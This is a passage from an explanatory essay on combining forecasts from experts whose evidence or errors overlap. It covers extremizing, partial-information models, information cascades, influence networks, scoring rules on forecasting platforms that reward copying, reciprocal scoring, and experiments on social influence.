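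The experts' starting probability matters as much here as it did for independent evidence. If the five had started from 30%, the right answer would be 88%. If they had started from 90%, their 70% forecasts would be evidence against the event, and the right answer would be 49%.

Multiplying the average shift by more than 1 is a form of extremizing. Many forecasters extremize by moving an average towards the nearer of 0 and 1, but Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, show that this can be the wrong direction. In their example, it rains on 20% of days, and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The forecasters have found evidence of rain, so the combined forecast should be above 30%. With an effective number of 2, it would be 42%. Moving the average away from 50% by the same factor would give 16%, as if the forecasters had found evidence of a dry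 day.

Satopää and Ungar also explain why averages need extremizing. A calibrated forecaster who learns more makes forecasts that vary more from case to case. A combined forecast that used everyone's information would therefore vary at least as much as the forecasts of the best-informed person. A weighted average never varies more than the most variable forecast in it, and medians also tend to reduce variation. Averages and medians cancel measurement errors well, but they don't combine the different information people have.

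### Overlapping information

The correlated-error model treats experts as noisy instruments measuring the same thing. Another approach assumes that experts make no mistakes but that each has seen only part of the evidence. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied experts whose opinions depend on each other because they share information. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, built a general model of this kind, called the partial information framework.

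In their main version, there is a pool of many small pieces of evidence, some for the event and some against it. The event happens if the total is positive. Each forecaster sees the sum of some part of the pool and correctly works out the probability that the total is positive. Two numbers describe the overlap when all forecasters are alike:

- δ is the share of the pool that each forecaster uses.
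- λ is the share of a forecaster's evidence that any one other forecaster also uses.

An imaginary election with 100 equal districts works in much the same way. Each district's result is independent of the others and equally likely to favour either candidate, and the candidate with the larger total wins. Two forecasters have each seen the results from 30 districts, so δ is 0.3. If both have seen 15 of the same districts, λ is 0.5. A forecaster would give each candidate a 50% chance before seeing any results and would know the winner after seeing all of them.

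Satopää and colleagues combine the forecasts on the probit scale, which is similar to log odds. It converts a probability p into the number z for which a standard normal variable is below z with probability p, so that 50% is 0 and 70% is 0.52. For N similar forecasters, the best combination multiplies their average z by

γ × √[(1 − δ) / (1 − γδ)], where γ = N / [1 + (N − 1)λ]

The first factor, γ, has the same form as the effective number of experts, with λ in place of ρ. The square root is at least 1, and it grows as the forecasters together cover more of the pool.

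Suppose both election forecasters give the same candidate a 70% chance. If they have seen the same 30 districts, λ and the multiplier are both 1, and the right answer is still 70%. If they share half their districts, the multiplier is 1.44 and the answer is 77%. If they share none, the multiplier is 2.65 and the answer is 92%. Less overlap calls for more extremizing because the second forecast adds more new evidence.

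The 92% is higher than the 84% that comes from adding up, because the districts are not independent given the outcome. Gneiting and Ranjan's example of two unrelated quantities had the same structure. In a more extreme case, where each forecaster had seen a separate half of the districts, two forecasts of 70% would mean that the candidate was ahead in both halves and so was certain to win.

The two models also give different results for large crowds. In the model with correlated errors, the common error remains however many experts join. In the election, if each new forecaster saw a random 30 districts, a large enough crowd would cover the whole country, and its combined forecast would approach certainty. The election is a better analogy when the evidence that would settle a question already exists and is scattered among many people. If much of that evidence doesn't exist yet, as with the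 collapse of a treaty in five years, part of the pool is hidden from everyone.

How much two forecasters' information overlaps depends on the evidence they use, not just the evidence they have. Satopää and colleagues mention a forecaster who believes that the economy decides elections and looks only at economic indicators. She could read the same newspapers as a colleague who studies campaign speeches and still use very little of the same evidence.

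They generally advise averaging the forecasts of people who work closely together, and extremizing more when people have studied separate sources. They also prove that, unless the forecasters all use the same information, the forecast of someone who had seen all their evidence would more often than not be more extreme than their average forecast on the probit scale. Extremizing slightly is therefore more likely to help than to hurt in this model.

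#### The superforecaster test

Satopää and colleagues tested their method on 44 superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in an earlier year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The group forecast 123 events, 23 of which happened, with an average of 24 forecasts per event. For each event, the researchers used only the forecasts to estimate how much information the forecasters had (δ) and how much of it overlapped (λ). They could do this because, in the model, better-informed forecasters tend to give probabilities further from 50%, and forecasters who share more information tend to give probabilities closer to each other.

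| Method | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 0.132 | 0.026 | 0.045 |
| Average of log odds | 0.128 | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| Average on the probit scale | 0.128 | 0.023 | 0.047 |
| Partial information method | 0.123 | 0.020 | 0.049 |

The new method did best on every measure, but the differences are small for a sample of 123 events. It also assumes a starting probability of 50%, but only 19% of the events happened. Some of its advantage could therefore come from pushing low forecasts down towards the base rate, which would help even if the forecasters' evidence overlapped completely.

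In the wider tournament, the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needed little or no extremizing. Satopää and colleagues explain that the superforecasters knew a lot and worked in groups, so δ and λ were both high. Each member's forecast already included most of what the team knew, so combining the forecasts could add little.

This explanation is plausible, but the data are only a weak test of it. The model implies that greater expertise by itself calls for more extremizing, but in the tournament data, forecasts from people who rated their own expertise highly needed less. Satopää and colleagues reconcile the two by supposing that experts also share more information. A direct test would need a separate measure of how much information the forecasters shared.

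#### When the amount of overlap isn't enough

Knowing exactly how much evidence two forecasters share may not be enough to determine how to combine their forecasts. In a medical version of an abstract example from Satopää and colleagues, half of all patients smoke, half are old, and smoking is unrelated to age. One doctor knows only whether a patient smokes, and another knows only whether the patient is old, so they share no information.

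Suppose the risk of a disease is 70% for anyone who smokes or is old, and 30% for everyone else. The first doctor gives smokers 70% and non-smokers 50%, and the second gives old patients 70% and young ones 50%. Now suppose the risk is 90% for old smokers and 50% for everyone else. Both doctors would make the same forecasts as often as before, and would still be perfectly calibrated. But when both say 70%, the patient's risk is 70% in the first case and 90% in the second. No measure of overlap captures this difference, which arises because either factor alone raises the risk in the first case, while the second requires both.

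### Jars with some marbles in common

Weatherson extends the marble example to partial overlap. Carmen now replaces only some of the nine unmarked marbles before she shows Ivy's jar to Zack, and the listener knows how many she replaced.

There is an exact answer for every case, but the formula is long. Weatherson computed the answers and noticed that they move in almost a straight line as the number of replaced marbles rises. He therefore suggests an approximation, where k is the share of the evidence that is independent:

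(1 − k) × geometric average + k × independent-evidence formula

The geometric average of two probabilities y and z is √(yz) / [√(yz) + √((1 − y)(1 − z))], which is the same as averaging their log odds. It applies in full when k is 0. When k is 1, the listener adds up the evidence.

Suppose both experts say 70% and half of their evidence is shared. The geometric average is 70% and the independent-evidence formula gives 84%, so the approximation gives about 77%. The election model gave the same figure for half overlap, and the log odds correction with ρ = 0.5 gives 76%. The three results are nearly equal, even though the approaches represent sharing in quite different ways.

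They disagree more about rare events. A low starting probability can change the picture a lot in Weatherson's own setup, although he writes that other starting probabilities typically don't change it much. Suppose the urn is very large and only 1% of its marbles are white. Ivy and Zack each find exactly one white marble among their ten, so each says 10%. Carmen has replaced five of the nine unmarked marbles. The two experts have probably seen the same white marble, because finding two different ones would be a coincidence. If so, it is one of the five marbles that were in both jars, which include the marked marble. The probability that the marked marble is white is therefore 19%, a little below one in five.

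The straight-line approximation, with k equal to 5/9, gives 35%. The log odds correction does better, giving 22% if ρ is 4/9. A forecaster who combines small probabilities should therefore work in log odds instead of mixing the probabilities directly.

In another of Weatherson's examples, one expert knows everything the other does. Carmen fills a jar with the marked marble and 19 others, and one expert inspects it and rounds her probability to the nearest 10%. Carmen then removes ten of the unmarked marbles and shows the jar to the other expert. The second inspection is more informative because the marked marble is now one of only ten. The listener hears both experts' probabilities but doesn't know which expert saw the jar with fewer marbles.

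In this case the listener should mostly follow the expert whose estimate is further from the starting probability of 50%, because that expert is usually better informed and the other's caution mostly reflects a lack of evidence. If the experts say 50% and 80%, the right answer is 80%, while averaging would give 65%. If they say 30% and 60%, the right answer is 35%, while averaging would give 45%. This reasoning fails if some experts are overconfident, which can't happen in the marble game.

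Weatherson lists several complications that his approximation doesn't cover. The listener may not know k, in which case the forecasts provide evidence about it. Replacing one marble can change an expert's probability by at most ten percentage points, so if Ivy says 30% and Zack says 70%, Carmen must have replaced at least four. With more than two experts, the number of quantities needed to describe the overlap roughly doubles with each added expert, because any group of them could share evidence that no one else has. Ten experts form 1,023 such groups. A model with a single ρ avoids this only by assuming that every pair of experts is alike.

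### Measured dependence among experts

Researchers can measure dependence when experts answer questions whose true answers become known. In structured expert judgement, specialists estimate uncertain quantities from their field, such as emissions or the growth of a volcano's dome. For each quantity, they give a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Researchers include some of the questions only to test the experts.

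Cooke analysed 40 panels of this kind, with 698 experts and more than 10,000 forecasts. For each forecast, he recorded the percentile of the expert's distribution at which the true value fell, and compared these percentiles between experts. The average correlation between two experts on the same panel was 0.39, and he could reject independence for most experts. There was much less clustering among experts in whether their ranges contained the true value. Agreement between experts did not predict how well a panel performed.

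If 0.39 is a reasonable proxy for ρ, a panel of 17 experts (about the average size in Cooke's data) is equivalent to 2.3 independent experts, and no panel, however large, could be equivalent to more than 2.6.

Modelling the dependence between experts seems to improve forecasts. Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, examined every study in a large database at Delft University of Technology. He found correlations between experts more often than correlations between one expert's answers to different questions. In the studies where experts were correlated, accounting for the correlation improved forecasts. Wilson and Farrow (2018), in *Combining Judgements from Correlated Experts*, discuss an investigation of 45 studies in which Bayesian methods that include correlations generally performed better than methods that omit them. They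 attribute the correlations to shared biases, backgrounds and experience.

Economic forecasts show even stronger dependence. Diebold and colleagues studied the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 2023, which averaged 38 participants. The correlation between forecasters' errors was 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation, depending on how far ahead they forecast. For the shortest horizon, the formula implies that 38 forecasters are equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters for growth and 1.7 for inflation. Averaging five growth forecasts reduced the mean squared error by 16% compared with a single forecast, and averaging fifteen reduced it by less than 19%.

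Diebold and colleagues also prove that the formula for the error of an average can hold even when some pairs of forecasters are more correlated than others. It holds exactly if we average over all possible groups of a given size and use average variances and covariances. The formula's close fit to the survey data is therefore not evidence that the forecasters were all alike.

#### Shared ignorance

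High error correlations don't always mean that experts share evidence, because the experts may all have failed to foresee the same thing. Diebold and colleagues note that forecasters tend to predict too much growth as a recession begins, most dramatically in the pandemic. The forecasters' errors would have been correlated even if each had studied entirely different data.

Suppose two forecasters in the imaginary election have each seen ten districts, with none in common, and each predicts the candidate's final lead. Each forecaster's error is the lead in the 90 districts she hasn't seen, and neither forecaster has seen 80 of those. Their errors therefore have a correlation of 80/90, or 0.89, although they share no evidence. Treating them as 1.06 experts because of this correlation would discard almost half of their combined evidence.

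The log odds correction depends on the correlation between the experts' signals with the outcome held fixed. For yes-or-no questions, an analyst can estimate this correlation in three steps: compute how far each expert's log odds shifted from the starting value on each question, subtract that expert's average shift across questions with the same outcome, and correlate what remains between experts. Correlations between errors in predicted quantities, like those from the economic survey, are only a rough guide to it and may greatly overstate how much evidence the forecasters share.

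#### Experts who come in clusters

Using a single correlation for all experts can also hide a useful minority whose errors are less correlated with the rest. Suppose nine of ten experts belong to one school and have error correlations of 0.8 with each other, while the tenth has a correlation of only 0.1 with each of the nine. A simple average of all ten is as informative as 1.4 independent experts. The best weighted average raises the tenth expert's weight from 10% to 45% and is as informative as 2.0 independent experts. Hartley and French (2021), in *Bayesian Modelling of Dependence Between Experts*, take a similar approach to correlations by grouping experts into clusters.

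### Where the corrections fail

All of these methods need information that forecasters often lack. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of a patient who takes five tests for a disease. If a false positive on one test raises the chance of a false positive on another, a patient who treats the tests as independent will update too much. If two tests detect different types of the disease, they complement each other. The patient could combine the results correctly if she knew all the statistical relationships between the tests, but she may not have this data.

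Correlations between experts are similarly hard to estimate without many resolved questions. Structured expert judgement panels answer an average of 14 test questions. With so few, an estimated correlation of 0.39 between two experts has a standard error of about 0.23. Averaging over many pairs helps less than one might expect, because all the pairs answered the same questions. Even with more than fifty years of quarterly data, Diebold and colleagues report a standard error of 0.08 for the correlation in short-range inflation forecasts.

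Uncertainty about the correlation ρ matters most when there are many experts and ρ is low. If ρ is 0.05, 100 experts count as 17 independent experts, and if it is 0.2, they count as fewer than 5. For a new kind of event with no resolved questions, the analyst has to guess the correlation or borrow one from another subject. Pivoting, in which forecasters also predict what others will say, is one method meant to work without a track record.

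The log odds correction also assumes that all experts start from the same probability. Suppose two experts both say 10%, but one started from 1% and the other from 30%. The first has found evidence for the event, worth +2.40 in log odds, and the second has found evidence against it, worth −1.35. If ρ is 0.2, a listener who starts from 1% and knows both experts' starting points should move only to 2.4%, because the second expert's evidence cancels more than half of the first's. If she wrongly assumes that both experts started from 1%, she will move to 35%.

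Overconfidence is a further problem because the partial information framework assumes that every forecaster is calibrated, and so treats a forecast far from 50% as well informed. If the forecaster is merely overconfident, extremizing exaggerates the forecast further.

Extremizing does the most harm when the overlap is much higher than the analyst thinks. Suppose ten experts start from 50% and all say 80%. An analyst who believes that ρ is 0.2 counts them as 3.6 independent experts and forecasts 99.3%. If ρ is really 0.8, they count as 1.2, and the right answer is 84%. The analyst's forecast adds 0.022 to the expected Brier score, while leaving the average at 80% would have added 0.002.

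Not extremizing is also risky, because staying at 80% adds 0.037 to the expected score if ρ is 0.2. An analyst who can't tell which correlation is right could double the average log odds, which gives 94%. This adds 0.009 if ρ is 0.8 and 0.003 if it is 0.2, so it is a good compromise.

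## How estimates spread from one forecaster to the next

Two forecasters' errors may be correlated because both read the same survey. Errors also become correlated when forecasters see each other's estimates before giving their own, and some ways of paying forecasters encourage this.

### Information cascades

In an information cascade, people follow earlier judgments and stop revealing their own evidence. Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described the effect in 1992. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the work that followed and sets out the simplest version of the model.

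Suppose analysts say in turn whether a treaty will collapse. They all start at 50%, and each has a private signal that is right two times in three, so a "yes" signal has a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1. The signals are independent given the outcome. Each analyst hears the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them, and anyone still at 50% when their turn comes tosses a coin.

1. Nora goes first and has only her own signal, so she repeats it. Suppose she says yes. Everyone can now infer that her signal was yes.
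2. Omar goes second. If his signal is also yes, his odds are 4 to 1 and he says yes. If his signal is no, it cancels Nora's, and he tosses a coin.
3. Pia hears two yeses. Nora's is worth 2 to 1. Omar's is worth less, because it may have come from the coin. He would say yes five times in six if the treaty will collapse and four times in six if it won't, so his answer is worth only 5 to 4. Together the two answers give odds of 5 to 2, or 71%. If Pia's own signal is no, it halves the odds to 5 to 4, or 56%, and she still says yes.

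Pia says yes whatever her signal is, so the other analysts can't learn anything about her signal from her answer. The fourth analyst is in the same position and does the same, as does everyone after that. No one has made a mistake. Pia gives the answer that is more likely to be right, but the analysts after her have to do without her evidence.

Cascades start quickly in this model. The first two answers match 78% of the time, which starts a cascade. If Nora and Omar disagree, their signals cancel and the next two analysts start over, so there is a 95% chance that a cascade has begun by the fourth answer. The cascade is wrong 29% of the time, however many analysts join it. If 101 analysts had all published their signals instead, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

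If ten analysts in a row say yes, the correct odds are still 5 to 2, but a reader who treats their answers as independent signals gets odds of 1,024 to 1.

Because a cascade rests on little evidence, a little new evidence can end it. Suppose the tenth analyst publishes her signal, and it is a no. The odds fall from 5:2 to 5:4. If the eleventh analyst's signal is also no, her probability is 38%, and she says no. Bikhchandani and colleagues think this fragility may explain why fads rise and collapse so easily. They also mention a study in which patients waiting for transplants refused good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had refused them.

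### Stating probabilities instead of choices

The cascade depends on the analysts giving only yes-or-no answers. If they state probabilities instead, Nora says 67%. Omar then says 80% if his signal is yes and 50% if it is no, which reveals his signal. If he says 80% and Pia's signal is no, she says 67%, and the drop reveals her signal to the next analyst. No cascade starts because every signal changes the stated probability.

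In such a sequence, the latest forecast already contains everyone's evidence, so a reader should copy it. If the three forecasts are 67%, 80% and 67%, the right answer is 67%, because the signals were two yeses and a no. Averaging the forecasts gives 71%, and combining them as if they were independent gives 94%.

This works only if people know what each forecaster had already read. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that in real networks people often don't know whom an earlier forecaster could observe.

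Rounding can bring the cascade back, especially when each person's evidence is weak. Suppose the latest public estimate is 10%, and every forecaster has a signal that is right 55% of the time. A signal in favour would move a forecaster's estimate to 12%, and one against would move it to 8%. If everyone rounds to the nearest five percentage points, they all report 10%, and the next forecaster learns nothing from them. A hundred people could repeat 10%, even though their combined signals would typically have raised the estimate to about 45% if the event was going to happen, and lowered it to about 1.5% if it wasn't.

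Evidence is also lost when forecasters keep it to themselves. If Omar's evidence points to "no" but he posts Nora's 67% because he trusts her judgment more than his own, other forecasters can't take his evidence into account. Publishing his independent impression next to the 67% would have let them do so.

### Networks with one widely read source

Forecasters seldom speak only once and in a fixed order. In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a model in which people revise their estimates in rounds. In each round, each person replaces their estimate with a weighted average of their own and those of the people they listen to, using weights that never change. Bikhchandani and colleagues call models of this type mechanistic, because people follow a fixed rule and don't work out what each estimate is based on.

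Suppose Sam, Tess and Uma read Rosa's newsletter, and all four are estimating the same probability. In each round, the readers give half their weight to their own estimate and half to Rosa's. Rosa gives 70% to her own estimate and 10% to each reader's. Their estimates then change as follows.

| Round | Rosa | Sam | Tess | Uma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| 1 | 16% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
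| 2 | 17.2% | 15.5% | 18% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 17.4% | 16.4% | 17.6% | 18.9% |
| In the end | 17.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% |

The average of the four original estimates was 25%, but the group settles on 17.5% because Rosa's original estimate has a final weight of 62.5%, much more than a quarter, and each reader's has 12.5%. To derive these weights, let r be Rosa's and s each reader's. A person's final weight is the sum of their listeners' final weights, including their own, each multiplied by the share of attention that the listener gives them. Sam gets half of his own weight and a tenth of Rosa's, so s = 0.5s + 0.1r, which gives s = 0.2r. The four weights must add up to 1, so r + 3s = 1, which gives r = 0.625 and s = 0.125.

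If the four original errors were independent and equally large, the consensus is only as accurate as the average of 2.3 independent estimates. An outsider who sees four identical estimates cannot tell this from the numbers.

Adding more readers hardly helps. If Rosa has 1,000 readers and divides the same 30% of her attention among them, her final weight is still 62.5%, and the whole network is equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent people. If she ignores her readers, everyone's estimate ends up at her original 10%. Even if she replaces her own estimate with her readers' average in every round, her original estimate keeps a third of the final weight, because her readers had already factored it into their own estimates.

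In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2010), Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson worked out when a crowd of this kind stays accurate. They assume that people's first estimates equal the truth plus independent errors that average zero, and that the network eventually reaches agreement. As the network grows, the agreed estimate approaches the truth if and only if the most influential person's weight in that estimate shrinks towards zero.

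Rosa's network does not meet this condition. Even if her readers cut the weight they give her from half to a tenth, her final weight would still be 25%, no matter how many people subscribed.

The condition also doesn't help when everyone in the crowd starts with the same error, since no set of weights can average that error away. It applies to estimates of a quantity, not to probabilities. When people average calibrated probabilities based on separate evidence, the result is underconfident, even in the best-balanced network.

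### Scoring rules that reward copying

The way forecasting platforms score their users can make copying worthwhile. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) examined the relative Brier score, which is a forecaster's Brier score minus the average of everyone else's. They proved that, under this score, someone who knows nothing about a question should post the crowd's average forecast rather than skip it.

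Suppose three people forecast 20%, 40% and 60%, and a fourth copies their average of 40%. If the event happens, the three have an average Brier score of 0.387 and the copier has 0.360. If it doesn't happen, they average 0.187 and the copier has 0.160. The copier beats their average score by 0.027 either way. This margin always equals the variance of the other forecasts, so it doesn't depend on the outcome, and it is largest when the forecasters disagree most.

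In 2021, Metaculus, a website where users forecast thousands of questions, rewarded making many forecasts. One forecaster then in its top 50 thought that someone who thoughtlessly copied the community median could reach the top 100 within months. Christian Williams of Metaculus later acknowledged, in reply to a user, that always copying the community prediction would earn a high score on one of its accuracy measures. Williams wrote that Metaculus reduces the problem somewhat by hiding the community prediction for a time, and that it was considering measures that exclude forecasts close to that prediction.

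Copying does little harm to the copier's own calibration, but it makes the crowd slower to react. Suppose ten people study a question and say 20%, and forty others copy them. The ten then raise their forecasts to 60% in response to news, but the copiers don't return to update. The average rises only to 28%, and the median stays at 20%. Sempere and Lawsen are less worried about new users who start from the crowd forecast and adjust it a little, since even small adjustments may improve it.

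Scoring users against each other also discourages them from explaining their forecasts, because rivals can use the explanations. Eight of the top ten Metaculus forecasters had commented on 16% or fewer of the questions they had forecast. Other users then see mostly unexplained numbers and can't tell how much evidence supports them.

### Contests that reward exaggeration or hedging

If a contest pays only the top few places, forecasters have a reason to move away from the crowd, because someone who agrees with everyone else can't finish far ahead of them. A surprising forecast will probably lose, but it may win the contest.

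Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament in which one player knew the true probability distributions and faced 30 others. She reached the top three 13.5% of the time with honest forecasts and 17.3% of the time when she distorted her forecasts on two of the questions. The gain from distorting the forecast on a single question was much smaller in tournaments of about ten questions or more.

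*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) analyses contests in which only the forecaster with the best total score wins. In its smallest example, a forecaster who knows the true probability of a single event competes against one who knows nothing about it, and neither does best by reporting what she believes. If the true probability is 30%, the informed forecaster should say 0%, while the other should choose between 0% and 100% at random. The informed forecaster then wins 60% of the time.

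Monroe and colleagues show that the best forecaster may gain by moving towards the others' forecasts, even when there are enough questions that many organisers would assume people are honest. Suppose she knows that each event has a probability of either 10% or 90%, while her rivals always say 50%. If she is honest, she beats them as long as fewer than 30% of the events go against her forecast. If she says 30% and 70% instead, her expected score is worse, but she is more likely to win, because she beats them as long as fewer than 40% go against her.

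The best forecaster in the contest will be badly calibrated, since only 10% of the events to which she gives 30% will happen. A researcher who read her forecasts as sincere would conclude that she was underconfident. However, Monroe and colleagues find that two contestants will be roughly honest if each is unsure enough about the other's forecasts and neither expects to be far ahead.

### Reciprocal scoring

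Ordinary scoring also needs an outcome, which may come too late or never. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a manager who asks an employee how likely the firm is to go bankrupt. A bankrupt firm won't pay the employee for being right, so her best strategy is to say zero. Rewards for predicting a global catastrophe have the same flaw.

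Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a way around this. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and divides them into two separate teams. Each forecaster earns more the closer her forecast is to the other team's median. The organiser can pay her as soon as both teams have finished. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the organisers of a 2022 tournament on existential risk also asked forecasters to predict each other's forecasts.

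Karger and colleagues use a model to explain why this should produce honest forecasts. Each forecaster does some research and gets an unbiased but noisy signal of the right answer. She cares somewhat about being right, with strength α, and she also wants the prize, with strength π. Her best report is

(α × her estimate of the truth + π × her estimate of the others' average) / (α + π)

If the other forecasters also have unbiased signals, a forecaster's best guess at their average is the same as her best guess at the truth. She therefore reports what she believes, and a larger prize makes more research worthwhile.

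The model assumes the forecasters begin with no shared information about the answer. A published estimate gives them some, which changes the result. Suppose a study that everyone has read puts the answer at 100, while one forecaster's own research points to 200, and the two are equally reliable. Her best estimate of the truth is 150. But she knows the others have also read the study and are unlikely to have found what she found, so she expects their average to be lower. If everyone reasons this way and cares equally about the truth and the prize, she will report 133. As the prize becomes more important, her report approaches the published figure of 100.

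Lehmann describes the same weakness in simpler schemes that pay people for giving matching answers. Suppose two players must label a picture, and one of them recognises an Iberian lynx. She will write just "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species. At best, such schemes reveal what everyone already knows. Lehmann thinks reciprocal scoring gives people more reason to use private information, because a group's median can be more accurate than any one member's estimate.

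Karger and colleagues foresaw some of these problems. They imagine a forecaster who has found a useful article in an obscure language. If each member of the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, a team of fifty will miss it only 0.5% of the time, so she should use it in her forecast. This reasoning holds only if whoever finds the article tells the rest of the team.

Another risk is that forecasters agree on an answer out of laziness. In one example, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize if their answers match. They could all say zero, or 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these outcomes is stable because no forecaster gains by being the only one to change her answer. Serious work becomes the only stable choice if everyone knows that at least one of them always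 does it, and expects it to lead everyone to the same answer.

#### The two studies

In the first study, 1,284 people recruited online in June 2021 forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including vaccinations, oil prices and temperatures. They gave a median and four other percentiles for each. Karger and colleagues randomly assigned the participants to three groups. In one group, the five people whose forecasts were closest to the outcomes won $100 each. In another, the prizes went to the five who came closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. In the third, the winners were chosen at random.

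The table gives each group's median error on a standardised scale, where lower is better.

| Group | People | Error of the medians | Error of all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes by lot | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for matching outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prizes for matching the panel | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Forecasters who predicted the panel did as well on the main measure as those who predicted outcomes, and slightly worse on the other. Both groups clearly did better than the group whose prizes depended on luck.

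This is good evidence that people will make an effort to predict a respected panel, but weaker evidence for the full method because, as Lehmann points out, no two groups predicted each other. The superforecasters were competing to match the outcomes, so the participants' target depended on the outcomes too, which isn't the case when two teams are only trying to predict each other's medians.

The second study, in August 2020, used two teams, each with about a dozen forecasters who had excelled in earlier contests. They predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, and how each of 13 policies or bundles of policies would change those numbers if the government adopted it immediately. Each forecaster's bonus depended on how close her predictions were to the other team's median. The teams had no contact, but they ranked the policies very similarly, with rank correlations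 of 0.83 for deaths in 2020 and 0.85 for 2021. They expected the largest reduction in deaths from a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they thought would save over 40,000 lives in 2020.

Nobody can check that figure, because the government didn't adopt the policies in this form. The forecasts of total deaths could be checked, and they were too low. The pooled median for 2020 was 280,000, and the official count was just under 379,000. The median for 2021 was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The 2020 count was close to the forecasters' 75th percentile, so that miss alone doesn't show poor calibration. But nobody could have told from the two teams' agreement about the policies that they had underestimated the epidemic.

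In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of the 19 forecasters who responded said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, though they estimated the difference at only about 15% on average.

#### Errors that everyone shares

If both teams make the same mistake, reciprocal scoring rewards them for it. Sempere (2022), in *Better scoring rules*, compares the method to a Keynesian beauty contest. Keynes imagined a newspaper competition in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will find prettiest. Sempere argues that reciprocal scoring gives forecasters no incentive to predict reality directly, just as the contest gives readers no incentive to judge the faces for themselves.

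A shared source can also make the teams look better than they are. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, an otherwise favorable blog post about the method, compares the COVID-19 rankings with those in a leading scientific paper. It says that even a perfect match wouldn't be very impressive, since the forecasters might have found that paper and reported its results. Two teams that did this would also agree closely, but their agreement would add no evidence beyond the paper's.

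Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) raise the objection themselves in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. They write that agreement between teams does not guarantee truth and "may reflect shared misconceptions", and that the problem is worst for the effects of untried policies. They recommend that researchers treat reciprocal scores as an imperfect proxy and trust them only where they have been shown to reduce noise or bias, or to predict real outcomes. They would therefore pair long-range questions with related ones that resolve within a few years, and give the teams forecasts and explanations that had already improved accuracy on such shorter-range questions.

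These precautions are sensible, but they can expose a shared error only if it affects the questions that resolve early. Suppose both teams assume, based on the same paper, that a new technology will spread slowly for ten years and then quickly. Even if the assumption is wrong about what happens after ten years, their forecasts for the next three years could all be accurate, and each team would still earn its full reward for expecting the other to believe the assumption.

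## Experiments and field data on forecasters who see others' forecasts

Shared sources and visible forecasts could in theory damage calibration, but the extent depends on how people use the numbers they see. Researchers have studied this in laboratories, on forecasting platforms and in betting markets. Few measured calibration directly, which requires many resolved forecasts. Most measured accuracy, the spread of opinions or how confident people felt, so we have to infer the effects on calibration. The experiment with images of white blood cells is an exception because it compared reliability terms.

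### Groups that see each other's estimates

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich six questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. The students were in groups of twelve and estimated each answer five times in a row. Between rounds, they learned nothing about the others' answers on two questions, saw the group's average on two, and saw everyone's estimates on two. They earned money for accuracy, so nobody gained by conforming.

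The right answer to the murder question was 198, but a few enormous guesses raised the average of the students' first estimates to 838. The geometric mean, which is less sensitive to them, was 174, so Lorenz and colleagues did their analysis on a logarithmic scale.

Lorenz and colleagues found that when students saw others' estimates, their own moved much closer together, but the group's error hardly changed. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. The researchers measured this by counting the estimates above and below the truth and taking the smaller number. In a group of twelve, the best possible result is 6, and 0 means the truth lies outside the range. Seeing others' estimates lowered this number by about one. Students who saw them also rated their confidence higher, on a six-point scale, than students who did not.

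An identity links these results:

average squared error of individuals = squared error of the group's average + variance of the estimates

Suppose the truth is 100 and two people guess 60 and 120. Their average is 90, so the group's squared error is 100. The variance of the guesses is 900, and the average individual squared error is 1,000. After seeing each other's guesses, they move to 85 and 95. The average is still 90, but the variance falls to 25 and the average individual squared error to 125. Both people are now closer to the truth, but both guesses are too low, whereas the original guesses lay on either side of it.

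If the spread of estimates shrinks and the error of the group's average stays the same, individuals must have become more accurate on average. Becker (2018) notes in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* that a reanalysis of the Zurich data found this improvement in individual accuracy. Looking at the other answers was therefore sensible for each student, even though it didn't make the group's average much better.

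The study measured spread, accuracy and self-rated confidence, but not calibration, because the students gave no probabilities or ranges. The results do suggest that people would be overconfident if they assumed the truth probably lay within the range of a group's final answers.

#### When influence helps

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, found that seeing others' estimates can also improve a group's average. They recruited 1,360 people online for tasks such as guessing the number of sweets in a jar or the percentage of people in a photograph wearing hats. Each person gave three estimates. Most people were in networks of 40, and between rounds they saw the average estimate of the members they were linked to. In half of these networks everyone had the same number of links, and in the other half one randomly chosen person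 had many more than the rest. The other 320 people revised their estimates without seeing anyone else's.

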